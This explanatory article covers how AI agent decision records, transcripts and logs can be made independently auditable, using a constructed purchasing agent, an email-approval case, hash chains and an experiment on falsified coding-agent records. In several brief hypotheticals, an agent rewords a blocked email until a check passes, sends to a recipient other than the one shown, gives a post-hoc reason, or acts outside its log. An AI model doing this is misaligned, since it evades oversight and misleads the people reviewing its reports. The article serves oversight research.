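# Auditing AI decision records: what makes a decision log independently reviewable

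## Decision records and the three uses of reviewing them

A decision record is a structured entry about one decision of an AI system. It sets out the information and options the system had, the reasons it gave and the action it took, so that somebody who was not there can later check the decision, argue against it or learn from it. These records matter most for AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools over several steps, because an agent can send an email or place an order with nobody watching. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, but Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

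A record is independently reviewable when an outsider can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most agent systems now in use fall well short of this, because after an incident nobody can establish with confidence what happened, whether it complied with policy or who was responsible. It is a position paper, and its survey of the field (617 security findings in six open-source projects) bears on that claim only indirectly.

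These records have no standard name. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, calls them decision artifacts, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "evidence records", and the trade publication TechTarget uses decision trails. The contents differ too. Chernov's artifact includes the submitted goal, the versions of the policies in force, the circumstances at the time and every option the system considered. An evidence record has six parts, including the whole chain of delegation behind the action, the policy clauses that produced the decision and a cryptographic seal. None of them lists the alternatives, so a reader could find out on whose authority the agent acted but not what else it might have done. TechTarget focuses mostly on people who make decisions using AI advice, such as a recruiter who reads an AI summary of an interview, so its list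 includes what the human reviewer saw.

### A constructed example

Take a purchasing agent that has to order a machine part. This is a constructed example, not a real purchase. Two suppliers offer the part, the agent picks the dearer one, and its decision record looks like this:

- Decision: which supplier to order the part from
- Options: supplier A at 8,900 euros; supplier B at 9,400 euros
- Information available: price quotes from A and B
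- Reason given: "A often delivers late"
- Forecast: 90% chance that B delivers on time
- Action: ordered from B

The agent has paid 500 euros, or about 5.6%, more than the lower price to try to get a punctual delivery. An ordinary purchase ledger would show the 9,400 euros paid to B and nothing about A.

Working systems already write records roughly like this. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that reviews a person's smartphone reminders and decides which to add, change, keep or remove, with a limit of three a day. On every run it saves a log of the behavioural data it examined, the reminders it reviewed, its decision on each and its reasoning. One author tried the system on their own data to see whether it could start, fetch the data and save a record without help. The trial did not test the quality of the agent's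 reasoning. Users can also edit the instruction file that tells the agent what to record. This suits a researcher, but in a purchasing department it would let the people under review decide what the reviewer sees.

### How an agent produces the material

A language model by itself only produces text, so to buy a part it needs a harness, the software that runs an agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its record. The harness sends the model instructions and a list of the tools it may use, such as one that fetches quotes and one that places orders. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its input values. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, here the two prices. The model then calls the order tool with B as the supplier, the harness places the order, and the loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool.

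Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. Decision records also depend on both, so if a record lacks a reason, the model may never have given one or the harness may not have saved it.

Before answering or calling a tool, many current models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text in which they try approaches and check intermediate results. A reviewer would naturally look there for why the agent chose B, but the harness often never receives it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide to its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. By default, recent Claude models return no reasoning text, only an encrypted copy that the harness passes back unchanged so the model can continue from it.

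OpenAI's *Reasoning models* sets out a similar rule for OpenAI's own service, which hides the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. In a sample response from that guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) are reasoning tokens. The harness receives the reasoning token count but can read only about a seventh of what the model wrote.

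Anyone can download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss models. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks those who host the models to return the raw chain of thought by default, so a firm that runs one itself can store all of it.

All this affects how much a reader can conclude from the supplier record. The harness can copy the two prices and the order straight from the tools, and a reviewer can compare them with the suppliers' own paperwork. The reason and the 90% have to come from the model. The sentence "A often delivers late" would look the same whether it was the model's own words at the moment of choice, another model's summary of a longer argument, or what the model wrote when the harness asked it to fill in a form.

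### Event logs, transcripts and later explanations

An event log is an automatic, time-ordered list of what a system did, with or without reasons. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* in much the same way, as a chronological record of system activities. An event log of the purchase might have three lines with times: a quote request to A, a quote request to B and an order to B. Zhao prints such entries for a fictional agent that emails documents. They give the agent's version, the user it acted for, the tool, the recipient, a digital fingerprint of the attachment and the time. An investigator could work out from them what was sent and to whom, but not why the agent chose that document or recipient.

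Chernov tried to measure how much the difference matters, using policy decisions from a prototype and six questions an auditor might ask about them. The decision artifacts contained the answers to all six, while the comparison log contained the answers to two. That log came from admission control, software that accepts or rejects one proposed configuration at a time. The result deserves only modest weight, since Chernov devised both the artifact and the questions, and a log of that kind has no alternatives to list. The more interesting result is that Chernov could derive every decision again from its artifact alone, which was possible because explicit rules had produced the decisions. When a language model picks supplier B, there may be no such rule, and the reason field holds whatever text the model supplied.

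A transcript is the full text of one agent run, including inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and tool outputs. Anthropic defines it as the complete record of a trial, and also calls it a "trace" or "trajectory". It holds much more than a decision record and is harder to use. The choice of B may be buried in a run of forty steps, with A present only as a quote that the agent fetched and never mentioned again. The transcript is also incomplete if the provider withholds the raw reasoning. Even a complete transcript can be wrong about what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message says that the flight is booked, but the actual outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, an agent's record can say "ordered from B" when B has no such order.

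An explanation generated after a decision is new text. If the head of purchasing asks the agent a month later why it chose B, the model writes its reply from whatever text the harness provides, which may not include the original reasoning. The reasoning can be missing even a minute later. OpenAI illustrates this with a conversation in which inputs and outputs carry over from step to step but reasoning tokens are dropped. The reply can also draw on later events. If A has missed a delivery since the order, the agent could cite that as a convincing reason for choosing B, even though it could not have known about it when it ordered.

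A decision record can itself contain after-the-fact explanations. If the harness places the order and asks the model for its reason a second later, that reason is an after-the-fact explanation, even though it looks like any other entry in the record. A designer can avoid this by making the model state its reason in the same tool call that places the order, but the stated reason may still not be what caused the choice.

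### Audit, red-teaming and learning

A reviewer is a person or AI system that examines a decision record without having taken part in the decision. Reviewers have different purposes, and a record that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

An auditor checks the record against a stated policy or claim. NIST's *audit* entry includes several such definitions, most of which describe an independent examination of records for compliance with established policies and procedures. Without a policy there is nothing to audit. Zhao gives "our agent is safe" as an example of a claim that fails before anyone opens a record. Suppose the firm lets its buyers pass over the cheapest offer if they record a reason related to delivery or quality. The supplier record contains such a reason, so the purchase complies. The auditor doesn't need to check whether A really is often late unless the policy requires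 it.

Nian and colleagues allow a third verdict besides yes and no, "undecidable", when the record lacks a field that the policy depends on. If the firm also required a manager's approval for orders above 9,000 euros, nobody could tell from this record whether a manager had given it.

Red-teaming here means adversarial review that looks for the strongest case that a decision was wrong or unsafe. This is closer to the term's meaning in military planning than to its more common meaning in AI, which is attacking a system, such as by trying to trick a model into harmful output. The UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook* page, which introduces a Ministry of Defence guide, describes people who rigorously challenge an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions.

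A red-teamer reviewing the supplier record would focus less on the purchase's compliance than on weaknesses in the reasoning behind it. They would ask what "often" means, whether the agent looked at B's past deliveries or only at A's, whether a late part would have cost the firm more than 500 euros, and whether there was a third supplier. They would also consider whether the remark about A might have come from an email that B's salesman wrote and the agent read. The red-teamer produces an argument against the decision, which can be strong even if the decision was right.

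Someone who wants to learn from the record asks whether choices of this kind turn out well. If the 90% forecast is accurate, B will still be late on about one order in ten, so a single delivery, late or on time, can't show whether the forecast was right. They need many such records, each with the date the part arrived, which this record lacks.

Software developers already have a version of this routine. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* runs a financial-analyst agent on synthetic data, saves the traces, adds feedback from people and models, turns the feedback into repeatable tests and uses the results to propose changes to the harness. Because the lessons come from reviewers' opinions of the runs, a purchasing department that did the same could end up with an agent that explains its orders well but still chooses suppliers that deliver late.

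The three reviewers can easily disagree about the same purchase. It may satisfy the policy and rest on a false rumour about A, and B may deliver on the day regardless. How far any of them can rely on the record depends on five questions:

- Is the content sufficient? The supplier record gives no source for the claim about A.
- Is the record unaltered and complete? Somebody may have rewritten the reason after a complaint, or the agent may have placed a further order that left no entry.
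- Can the reviewer examine it freely? A firm that picks which records an auditor sees, or allows an hour for a month of purchases, can get a clean report out of honest entries.
- Did the stated reason drive the choice? The agent may have settled on B for some other cause and written down the reason that sounded best.
- Can anything be learned from it? The firm will find out when B delivered, but never when A would have.

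## What a record must contain to settle a reviewer's question

The supplier record shows that the agent gave a permitted reason, but it doesn't show whether a manager approved the order, and adding ten more price quotes wouldn't change that. Reviewers need to know which question a record has to settle before they can judge whether it contains enough.

### Reviewing the process behind a decision

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls an automated decision process reviewable if the organisation running it keeps the records others need to assess it against the law or some other standard. The paper takes this idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing such a decision usually examines how it was made rather than whether the outcome was right. It asks whether the official considered all the relevant information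 and nothing irrelevant, whether that information was accurate, and whether the official made the decision or left it entirely to somebody else. English law has no general duty to give reasons, so a court can often review a decision without them, provided it can find out what information the official had.

This approach gives more weight to the information in the supplier record than to the reason. The record lists only two price quotes, which don't normally show how punctual a supplier is. A reviewer can notice this without knowing how the model works or whether A is late.

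Cobbe and colleagues also want records from well before and after the decision. They divide the process into commissioning (why the organisation wanted the system, what it bought and which risks it assessed), model building, decision-making and investigation. Suppose whoever set up the purchasing agent never gave it access to the firm's delivery history. Every purchase record would then have the same gap, and a reviewer could read hundreds of them without tracing it to that setup choice. Written procedures can't replace records of what happened, because practice often departs from them.

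Often the gap comes from what they call unwitting opacity, where the people responsible don't think to record something. They propose working out in advance who will have to account to whom, then keeping information that is relevant to that relationship, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the person receiving it. They did not test this framework on a working system, and it leaves each organisation to interpret the hardest word, "relevant".

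Financial auditing has a more concrete test for the auditor's own working papers. An experienced auditor with no earlier connection to the job must be able to understand the work from the papers. The test is useful because it specifies the reader. The papers can leave out what any competent auditor knows, but they can't rely on anything that only the original team knew.

The test applies to an AI agent's record only by analogy, but it's easy to try. The firm could give the supplier record to an experienced buyer from another company and ask them to explain the order. The buyer would know what a quote is, but not where the 90% came from or whether the firm allows its buyers to pay more for punctuality. Anything the buyer had to ask about would be missing from the record.

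### Five dimensions and the missing field

Nian and colleagues derive five dimensions of auditability from the verdict an auditor has to deliver. A complete verdict states what the action was, its context, whether the action complied with a policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so a record can do well on four dimensions and fail on the fifth.

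| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The log lists a database call but omits the query and the data it returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | The log shows a sent email but omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | A tool needs prior approval and the log has no approval field |
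| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | The log names the agent that made a call but not the agent that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Staff can edit the log without leaving a trace |

The first dimension has two separate measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of required fields preserved for each recorded action. If an agent takes 20 relevant actions and the log lists all 20, but each entry has only three of the six fields an auditor needs, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 50%. A firm that reports only coverage can make a log that lacks necessary detail look excellent.

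The blocked email is a harder case. In their example, the agent tries to send an email, a policy check stops it, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether it was routine or the agent reworded it until it got through. They leave open how to interpret a log with no approval step, which could mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this.

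Records often don't show who was responsible for a decision because of how permission software works. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, existing policy engines, which check permissions, typically keep only the most recent caller in a chain of delegation. Suppose a factory manager asks a planning agent for a part and the planning agent passes the job to the purchasing agent. If the log names only the purchasing agent, a reviewer can't tell whether the order came from someone authorized to spend 9,400 euros.

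The paper's most useful result, on policy checkability, applies to structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A policy is undecidable on a record if even one field it requires is missing from every recorded step that could help to decide it. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it has large practical consequences. If a purchasing log has no "approved by" field, an auditor can't check whether managers approved orders above 9,000 euros, whether somebody approved each new supplier, or whether anybody approved their own order. All three rules stay undecidable for every purchase of the year, however many other entries the log has. Adding the field makes them checkable, but only for future purchases.

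As stated, the proposition is stricter than a sensible auditor would be. Suppose one policy requires both a manager's approval and a supplier from an approved list, and supplier B isn't on the list. The order breaks the policy whether or not a manager approved it, but under the proposition the policy is undecidable because the approval field is missing. The firm can avoid this by writing the two requirements as separate policies.

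For some policies, adding fields to the record can't settle whether the agent complied. The rule "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" requires someone to read the message and judge what a recipient could infer from it. Nian and colleagues exclude such rules from their framework and list them as an open problem. They also don't say how high a firm should score on each dimension before it calls its agent auditable.

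### From a claim to a verdict

Auditors usually have to assess more than one action. A firm will claim that its agent always gets approval, or never emails outsiders without permission, and the claim covers thousands of actions. Zhao calls such a claim auditable when four things are specified:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records required, which must be obtainable from named writers
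- the rule for reaching a verdict from those records

The definition adapts the questions professional auditors ask before they accept an assurance engagement, which are whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. All four elements must be in place before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise, a firm that finds an awkward email can then decide that the policy never covered that kind.

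Zhao proposes three possible verdicts for a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

The burden of proof is deliberately higher for confirming a claim about every action than for refuting it. If an agent placed 400 orders, a single unapproved one refutes the claim that a manager approved them all, even if records of other orders are missing. To confirm the claim, a reviewer must establish that all 400 orders were approved and that the agent could not have placed another without leaving an entry in the log.

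### An email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the method with the fictional email agent mentioned earlier, which reads and summarises a folder of documents and emails documents to people. The firm that runs it claims "a person approves every external email".

This claim doesn't specify a policy version, a period or which records it covers, so Zhao rewrites it. The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email must fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

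The new claim is much narrower than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. Even if the auditor found it supported, the firm would have no evidence for what it originally told people about *every* external email.

Three records matter: the log the agent writes itself, the authorisation server's record of grants, and the delivery record kept by the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. Zhao then varies which of these records the auditor has.

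In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows the agent to email any domain. That is more freedom than the agent needs, since it should be writing to only one outside lawyer. But the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true. A firm that answers a question about approvals with a screenshot of its approval settings leaves the reviewer with the same problem.

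In state B the auditor can follow one email through all three records. The agent's log names a grant. The server logged a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment hash, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 with a hash that it calculated itself. The records match, so this email met P-7. The claim about March still isn't supported, because the auditor has to match every other delivery too.

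In State C, the gateway delivered an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface that includes the user's name and a time but doesn't identify a grant. The server's grant log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant covering the email, so the email broke P-7 and contradicts the March claim.

The agent's interface wrote the confirmation, so the only evidence that the user approved the delivery comes from the system under audit. The agent also wrote the recipient and attachment hash in the log entry, so nothing independent shows that the user saw that recipient and that file when they clicked "confirm". A faulty agent could show the user one address and send to another, and its log would look the same as if the user had approved the press address. A grant prevents this because the server keeps its own copy of what the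 person approved. If the agent then changes the recipient or swaps the file, the delivery no longer matches that copy.

Zhao cites a draft internet specification for agent identity, known as AIMS, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The verdict still depends on P-7. If the firm's policy had accepted a click in the chat window, the same email might have complied. The verdict also doesn't establish whether the user wanted to send the email, and they may well have wanted to.

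The same problem would arise with the purchasing agent. If a manager approves "the order for the part" without naming the supplier and the price, the agent could order from anyone at any price and still have an approval on file. Binding the approval to supplier B and 9,400 euros prevents this. A specific approval can still cover several orders, and Zhao prefers approvals for a defined batch because people who confirm each action in turn may start to click without reading.

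In state D, as in state C, the agent's log records no grant for an email. The entry also lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The grant may have existed, so it would be wrong to report a violation, and the email is undecidable. The verdicts differ because the auditor can rely on the server's log to be complete only in state C.

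One objection is that this rewards bad record-keeping, since an auditor can't use a lost grant log as evidence against the firm. Zhao would have the auditor report the loss as a separate finding. If the firm's policy also requires it to keep the log for a set period, the loss is also a violation that the auditor can establish.

In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures and a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before, but it lists three emails with attachments while the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email. If the agent sent it, that broke P-7, but nobody can establish whether it did, so this case is also undecidable. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could probably have settled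 the question.

Zhao acknowledges that the case measures nothing and that the method is untested. Testing it properly would mean planting known violations in complete records, deleting some of the fields and logs, and counting how often auditors reached the right verdict. Until somebody does this, the case mainly shows how much an auditor's verdict depends on small details, such as an identifier or an hour of server logs, that a firm could easily have kept.

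### What laws and standards require

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* summarises the Act's logging duties. Article 12 requires logs from high-risk systems to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the product goes on the market, and let the organisations using the system monitor its operation. It prescribes no format or specific fields for these broad purposes. Article 13 requires instructions on how to collect and interpret the logs, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep them for at least six months.

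Six months is short for some disputes. If a person learns a year later that an agent rejected their loan application for a bad reason, the lender may already have deleted the log, although other rules may require financial firms to keep logs longer. The duties also depend on what the system is for. Assessing credit, filtering job applications and triaging emergency calls are high-risk uses. Ordering machine parts probably isn't, so the Act may not require the purchasing firm to keep a log.

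According to the National Law Review, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the three just mentioned. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start from 2 August 2026, the date Help Net Security gave. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, Zhao gives 2 August 2028.

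Two technical standards should eventually give companies more detail, but neither is final:

- ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and Zhao found it still there in September.
- prEN 18229-1 is a European standard on the same subject. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft itself, went to national members for enquiry in May. By 29 September its listed status was "under approval", according to Zhao.

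iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue entry for an earlier draft, lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version. If that holds, companies will have less than six months between publication and the December deadline.

Even finished standards may leave each firm with the hardest part, which is deciding what fields to log. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes prEN 18229-1 as not specific to any sector, and a general standard can hardly anticipate the fields that one company's purchasing rules depend on. The seven minimum audit fields in AIMS, for example, include the action the agent requested but, as Zhao points out, not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would record that the agent sent an email but not who received it, so an auditor couldn't check P-7 even if the firm had followed the specification.

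Some stricter guidance for agent developers recommends logging tool inputs and outputs, the plans an agent rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Rejected plans would be valuable in the supplier case, where the agent may have considered splitting the order or asking A for a guarantee. But if the provider withholds the raw reasoning, the harness may have to prompt the model to list the plans it rejected, and nothing guarantees that the model considered them. Recording how information influenced a decision is harder still, because that is a claim about what caused the decision.

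### Why not log everything?

A firm has reason to record everything, because it doesn't know which questions it will face and nobody can add a missing field after the event. A full transcript is more likely to contain the answer than a form with six fields. Recording also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that software which intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. They built that software themselves, but an independent test would have to find a much longer delay to change the conclusion.

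Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate logging needs vast storage and can make a process harder to understand, because reviewers have too much to sift through. Organisations can overwhelm reviewers this way by accident or on purpose. A firm that wants to hide an awkward purchase can hand over its transcript along with those of 10,000 others. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 800 hours.

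Privacy is a stronger objection because better search tools don't remove it. The sleep-support agent described earlier saves the behavioural data it examined on every run, which over a year could add up to a detailed record of someone's nights. Agents that handle job applications or benefit claims would collect more sensitive data. Cobbe and colleagues point out that such records can harm people if the wrong person obtains them, and that police and surveillance programmes may be interested in them. The people most at risk often have little say in whether the logging happens.

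A firm can reduce the risk by starting from the claims it expects to defend and keeping the fields needed to support them. Zhao recommends this for independent records such as the gateway's. It works well for predictable questions about approvals and spending limits, but badly for a red-teamer, who often asks questions nobody considered when the firm designed the log.

Nian and colleagues suggest other ways to limit exposure, including redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but they concede that they haven't established which preserve enough detail for an audit. That seems to depend on the reviewer's question. In the email case, P-7 requires only the attachment's hash. An auditor can compare the approved hash with the delivered one and confirm that the files match without reading either. If the question is whether the attachment contained a client's medical history, the auditor would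 need somebody to produce the original file, and could use the hash only to confirm that it was the right one.

Hashes don't fully protect privacy. Anyone can hash every phone number in a country and look for a match, so a plain hash of a phone number conceals very little.

A summary is easy to read, but whoever wrote it has already decided what matters. Suppose the purchasing agent had read in a message that A delivered late twice in March, both times during a port strike. A summary might reduce this to "A has a record of late deliveries". That is accurate enough for an auditor who only needs to confirm that the agent had a delivery-related reason. But a red-teamer would lose the best argument against the purchase, that the delays had little to do with A, and couldn't tell from the summary that anything was missing.

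A workable compromise is to keep a short decision record for a long time and the full transcript for a shorter period, under tighter access. The record includes a hash of the transcript, so while the transcript exists, a reviewer with permission can read it and check that it's the right one. The firm has to set the deletion date late enough to cover its slowest disputes, because after that date a reviewer can settle only the questions that the short record was designed to cover.

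## Checking a record without trusting whoever wrote it

A stored hash lets a reviewer check that a transcript hasn't changed since the firm computed the hash, but the transcript may already have been wrong or incomplete by then. A reviewer who doesn't trust the writer also has to check whether the transcript was complete and accurate when the harness wrote it.

The supplier record could fail any of these checks and pass the others. If somebody rewrites the reason later, the record has been altered. If an order leaves no entry, the log is incomplete even if every entry in it is accurate. An entry can also be false from the start, for example if the harness records A's quote as 9,500 euros when A asked for 8,900.

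Financial auditors make a similar distinction. Zhao borrows two terms from the auditing standard ISA 315: occurrence, which means that recorded events happened, and completeness, which means that every event was recorded. To test occurrence, auditors can take an entry and look for outside evidence of the event. To test completeness, they start from an outside source, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry.

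### A hash chain with three entries

The usual protection against later changes is a hash chain, in which the harness computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the amount in the new entry, and takes the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 0.

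| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quote from A, 8,900 euros | 3 × 0 + 8,900 = 8,900 | 924 |
| 2. Quote from B, 9,400 euros | 3 × 924 + 9,400 = 12,172 | 208 |
| 3. Order from B, 9,400 euros | 3 × 208 + 9,400 = 10,024 | 54 |

Suppose somebody later changes A's quote to 9,500 euros so that B looks cheaper. A reviewer who recalculates entry 1's fingerprint gets 527 instead of 924 and knows the record has changed. If that person also replaces 924 with 527, entry 2's fingerprint comes out as 14 instead of 208. Deleting entry 2 would also be detectable, because 54 would no longer follow from the fingerprint before it.

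The toy function is too weak for real use because a quote of 9,897 euros would give the same fingerprint as one of 8,900. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The toy function also covers only the amounts, so an editor could change a supplier's name without changing the fingerprint. Real chains have the same gap for any field their designers leave out of the hash.

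An editor who can write to the whole file can get around the chain even if the hash function is strong. They can recalculate everything after the false quote and get 527, 14 and 469, which is a consistent chain. They can also delete the last entry, since 924 and 208 are still correct without it. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package, goes too far in claiming that a chain you hold yourself proves nobody altered or reordered a record. In the article's own example, an operator can delete the records from an embarrassing Tuesday and re-seal the chain.

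The chain also can't reveal an entry that was false or missing from the start. If the agent places a second order with supplier C and the harness never logs it, the fingerprints are still 924, 208 and 54. If the harness originally records A's quote as 9,500 euros, the fingerprints are 527, 14 and 469, the same numbers the later editor produced. An outsider with only the file therefore can't tell an edited record from one that was false when the harness wrote it.

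### What signatures and witnesses add

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the harness signs the final fingerprint, a clerk who can edit the file but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid signature for the changed version. The signature also makes it hard for the firm to claim later that the log came from somebody else.

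Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of a four-level scale, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected ones. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. But a firm that holds its own signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again, so its signature is not independent evidence that the log is unaltered. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out what each of these mechanisms can support, and notes that a signature ties a record to a key without establishing that the signer was honest.

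An outside witness can detect re-sealing by the firm itself. The witness periodically stores a checkpoint, which in Halo-record is the number of entries and the latest hash. For the toy chain, those are 3 and 54. If the firm later produces a chain that ends in 469, or one with only two entries, it won't match the checkpoint. A customer gains nothing from the witness if the firm controls it. This advice is correct, but Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, has a commercial interest in it because he hopes to fund the work by hosting such a service.

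A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the witness stores one every midnight, the firm can rewrite a day's entries until that night's checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints shorten this period, but Brömme points out that they cost more and expose more metadata.

None of this helps with an order that the harness never logged, because the witness stores a hash of whatever the firm submits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained recorder that places its checkpoints on a blockchain, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

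### Why a verified log can't prove itself complete

Zhao gives a short proof of this limit. Suppose the firm claims that a manager approved every order in March. In one scenario, the agent placed two orders and a manager approved both. In another, the agent also placed a third order that nobody approved, and the harness left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, including its signatures and the witness's checkpoint.

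An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if there were three orders, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were two. Zhao calls a rule sound if it never returns either verdict wrongly, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" here. The same reasoning applies whenever someone could add a violating action to the history without changing any independent record the auditor reads.

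The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it write their own records and may omit an action, but never record one that didn't happen. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited team can't alter or forge those records. If the harness also invented entries, the claim would only be harder to support.

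If the approval log is complete, one unapproved order is still enough to refute the claim, because other hidden orders can't make it true. The assumption that the record contains no invented entries matters more here. If the order appears only in the agent's own log, a faulty harness might have recorded an order that was never placed, so the auditor would want to see the supplier's copy before reporting a violation.

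Real auditors don't demand certainty. They take samples and accept some risk of being wrong. Zhao's model leaves out both sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter), so it is fair to criticize the word "never" in the definition of soundness. But an auditor who picks fifty orders at random from the log can't pick one that was left out of it, so sampling still requires a list of orders from another source.

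Coverage figures need such a list too, and Brömme points out that the total has to come from an independent source. If suppliers' invoices show 400 orders and 396 of them are in the log, coverage is 99%. If the firm takes the total from its own log, it gets 396 out of 396, because the four unlogged orders are missing from both numbers. Even when the total comes from an independent source, 100% coverage includes only the events that somebody knew to expect.

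### Records that go wrong by accident

The proof shows what an incomplete record could hide, but not how often records are incomplete or whether a careful reader would notice. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigated both questions using agents that write and repair software.

A review of the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, mostly for coding, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the software wrote the log itself. The other thirteen lacked even that. A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another vendor gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed.

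No person checked the model's verdicts on this property. Two people rechecked 33 of its verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, one short of the researchers' 80% minimum, so the paper makes no claims about those properties. The survey also leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. The paper's conclusion that "no deployed framework" has an independent record is therefore broader than its evidence supports.

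Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the record that one harness, aider, keeps of its own runs, and made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, produced misleading records although nobody had tampered with them. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't allow, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. It doesn't save the rejected reply or record the rejection. In runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this and similar gaps affected 19 of 28 records, and 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing. Two of the missing calls have no known explanation.

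This sort of gap would matter a lot in a decision record. Suppose the purchasing agent first tried to order from A and B at the same time, and the harness refused and told it to send one order. The saved record would show only that the agent chose B. A red-teamer would want to know about the first attempt, but nothing in the record would indicate it.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account. They found that 33 (about 9%) would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

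### What readers can tell from the record alone

In the main experiment, five agent harnesses, all using Claude Sonnet 5, each ran fourteen programming tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs of up to seven minutes each. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The researchers later repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

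Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records. Each model received one run's record and two documents from outside the harness: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. It had to list the agent's steps, identify the fault in the software and say whether the agent had fixed it. In the tests described below, it also had to say whether anyone had altered the record. It had to quote the passages that supported each answer.

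The records clearly helped reviewers find the fault. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek named it in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. Five people read one record per task, and their majority answer was right for 11 of the 14 tasks. The exact percentages for the models depend on the grader. The strictest of the three grading models would have given 72%, 49% and 59%. Claude also named the fault in 64% of runs from the two outside documents alone, so the harness's record accounts for only part of the improvement.

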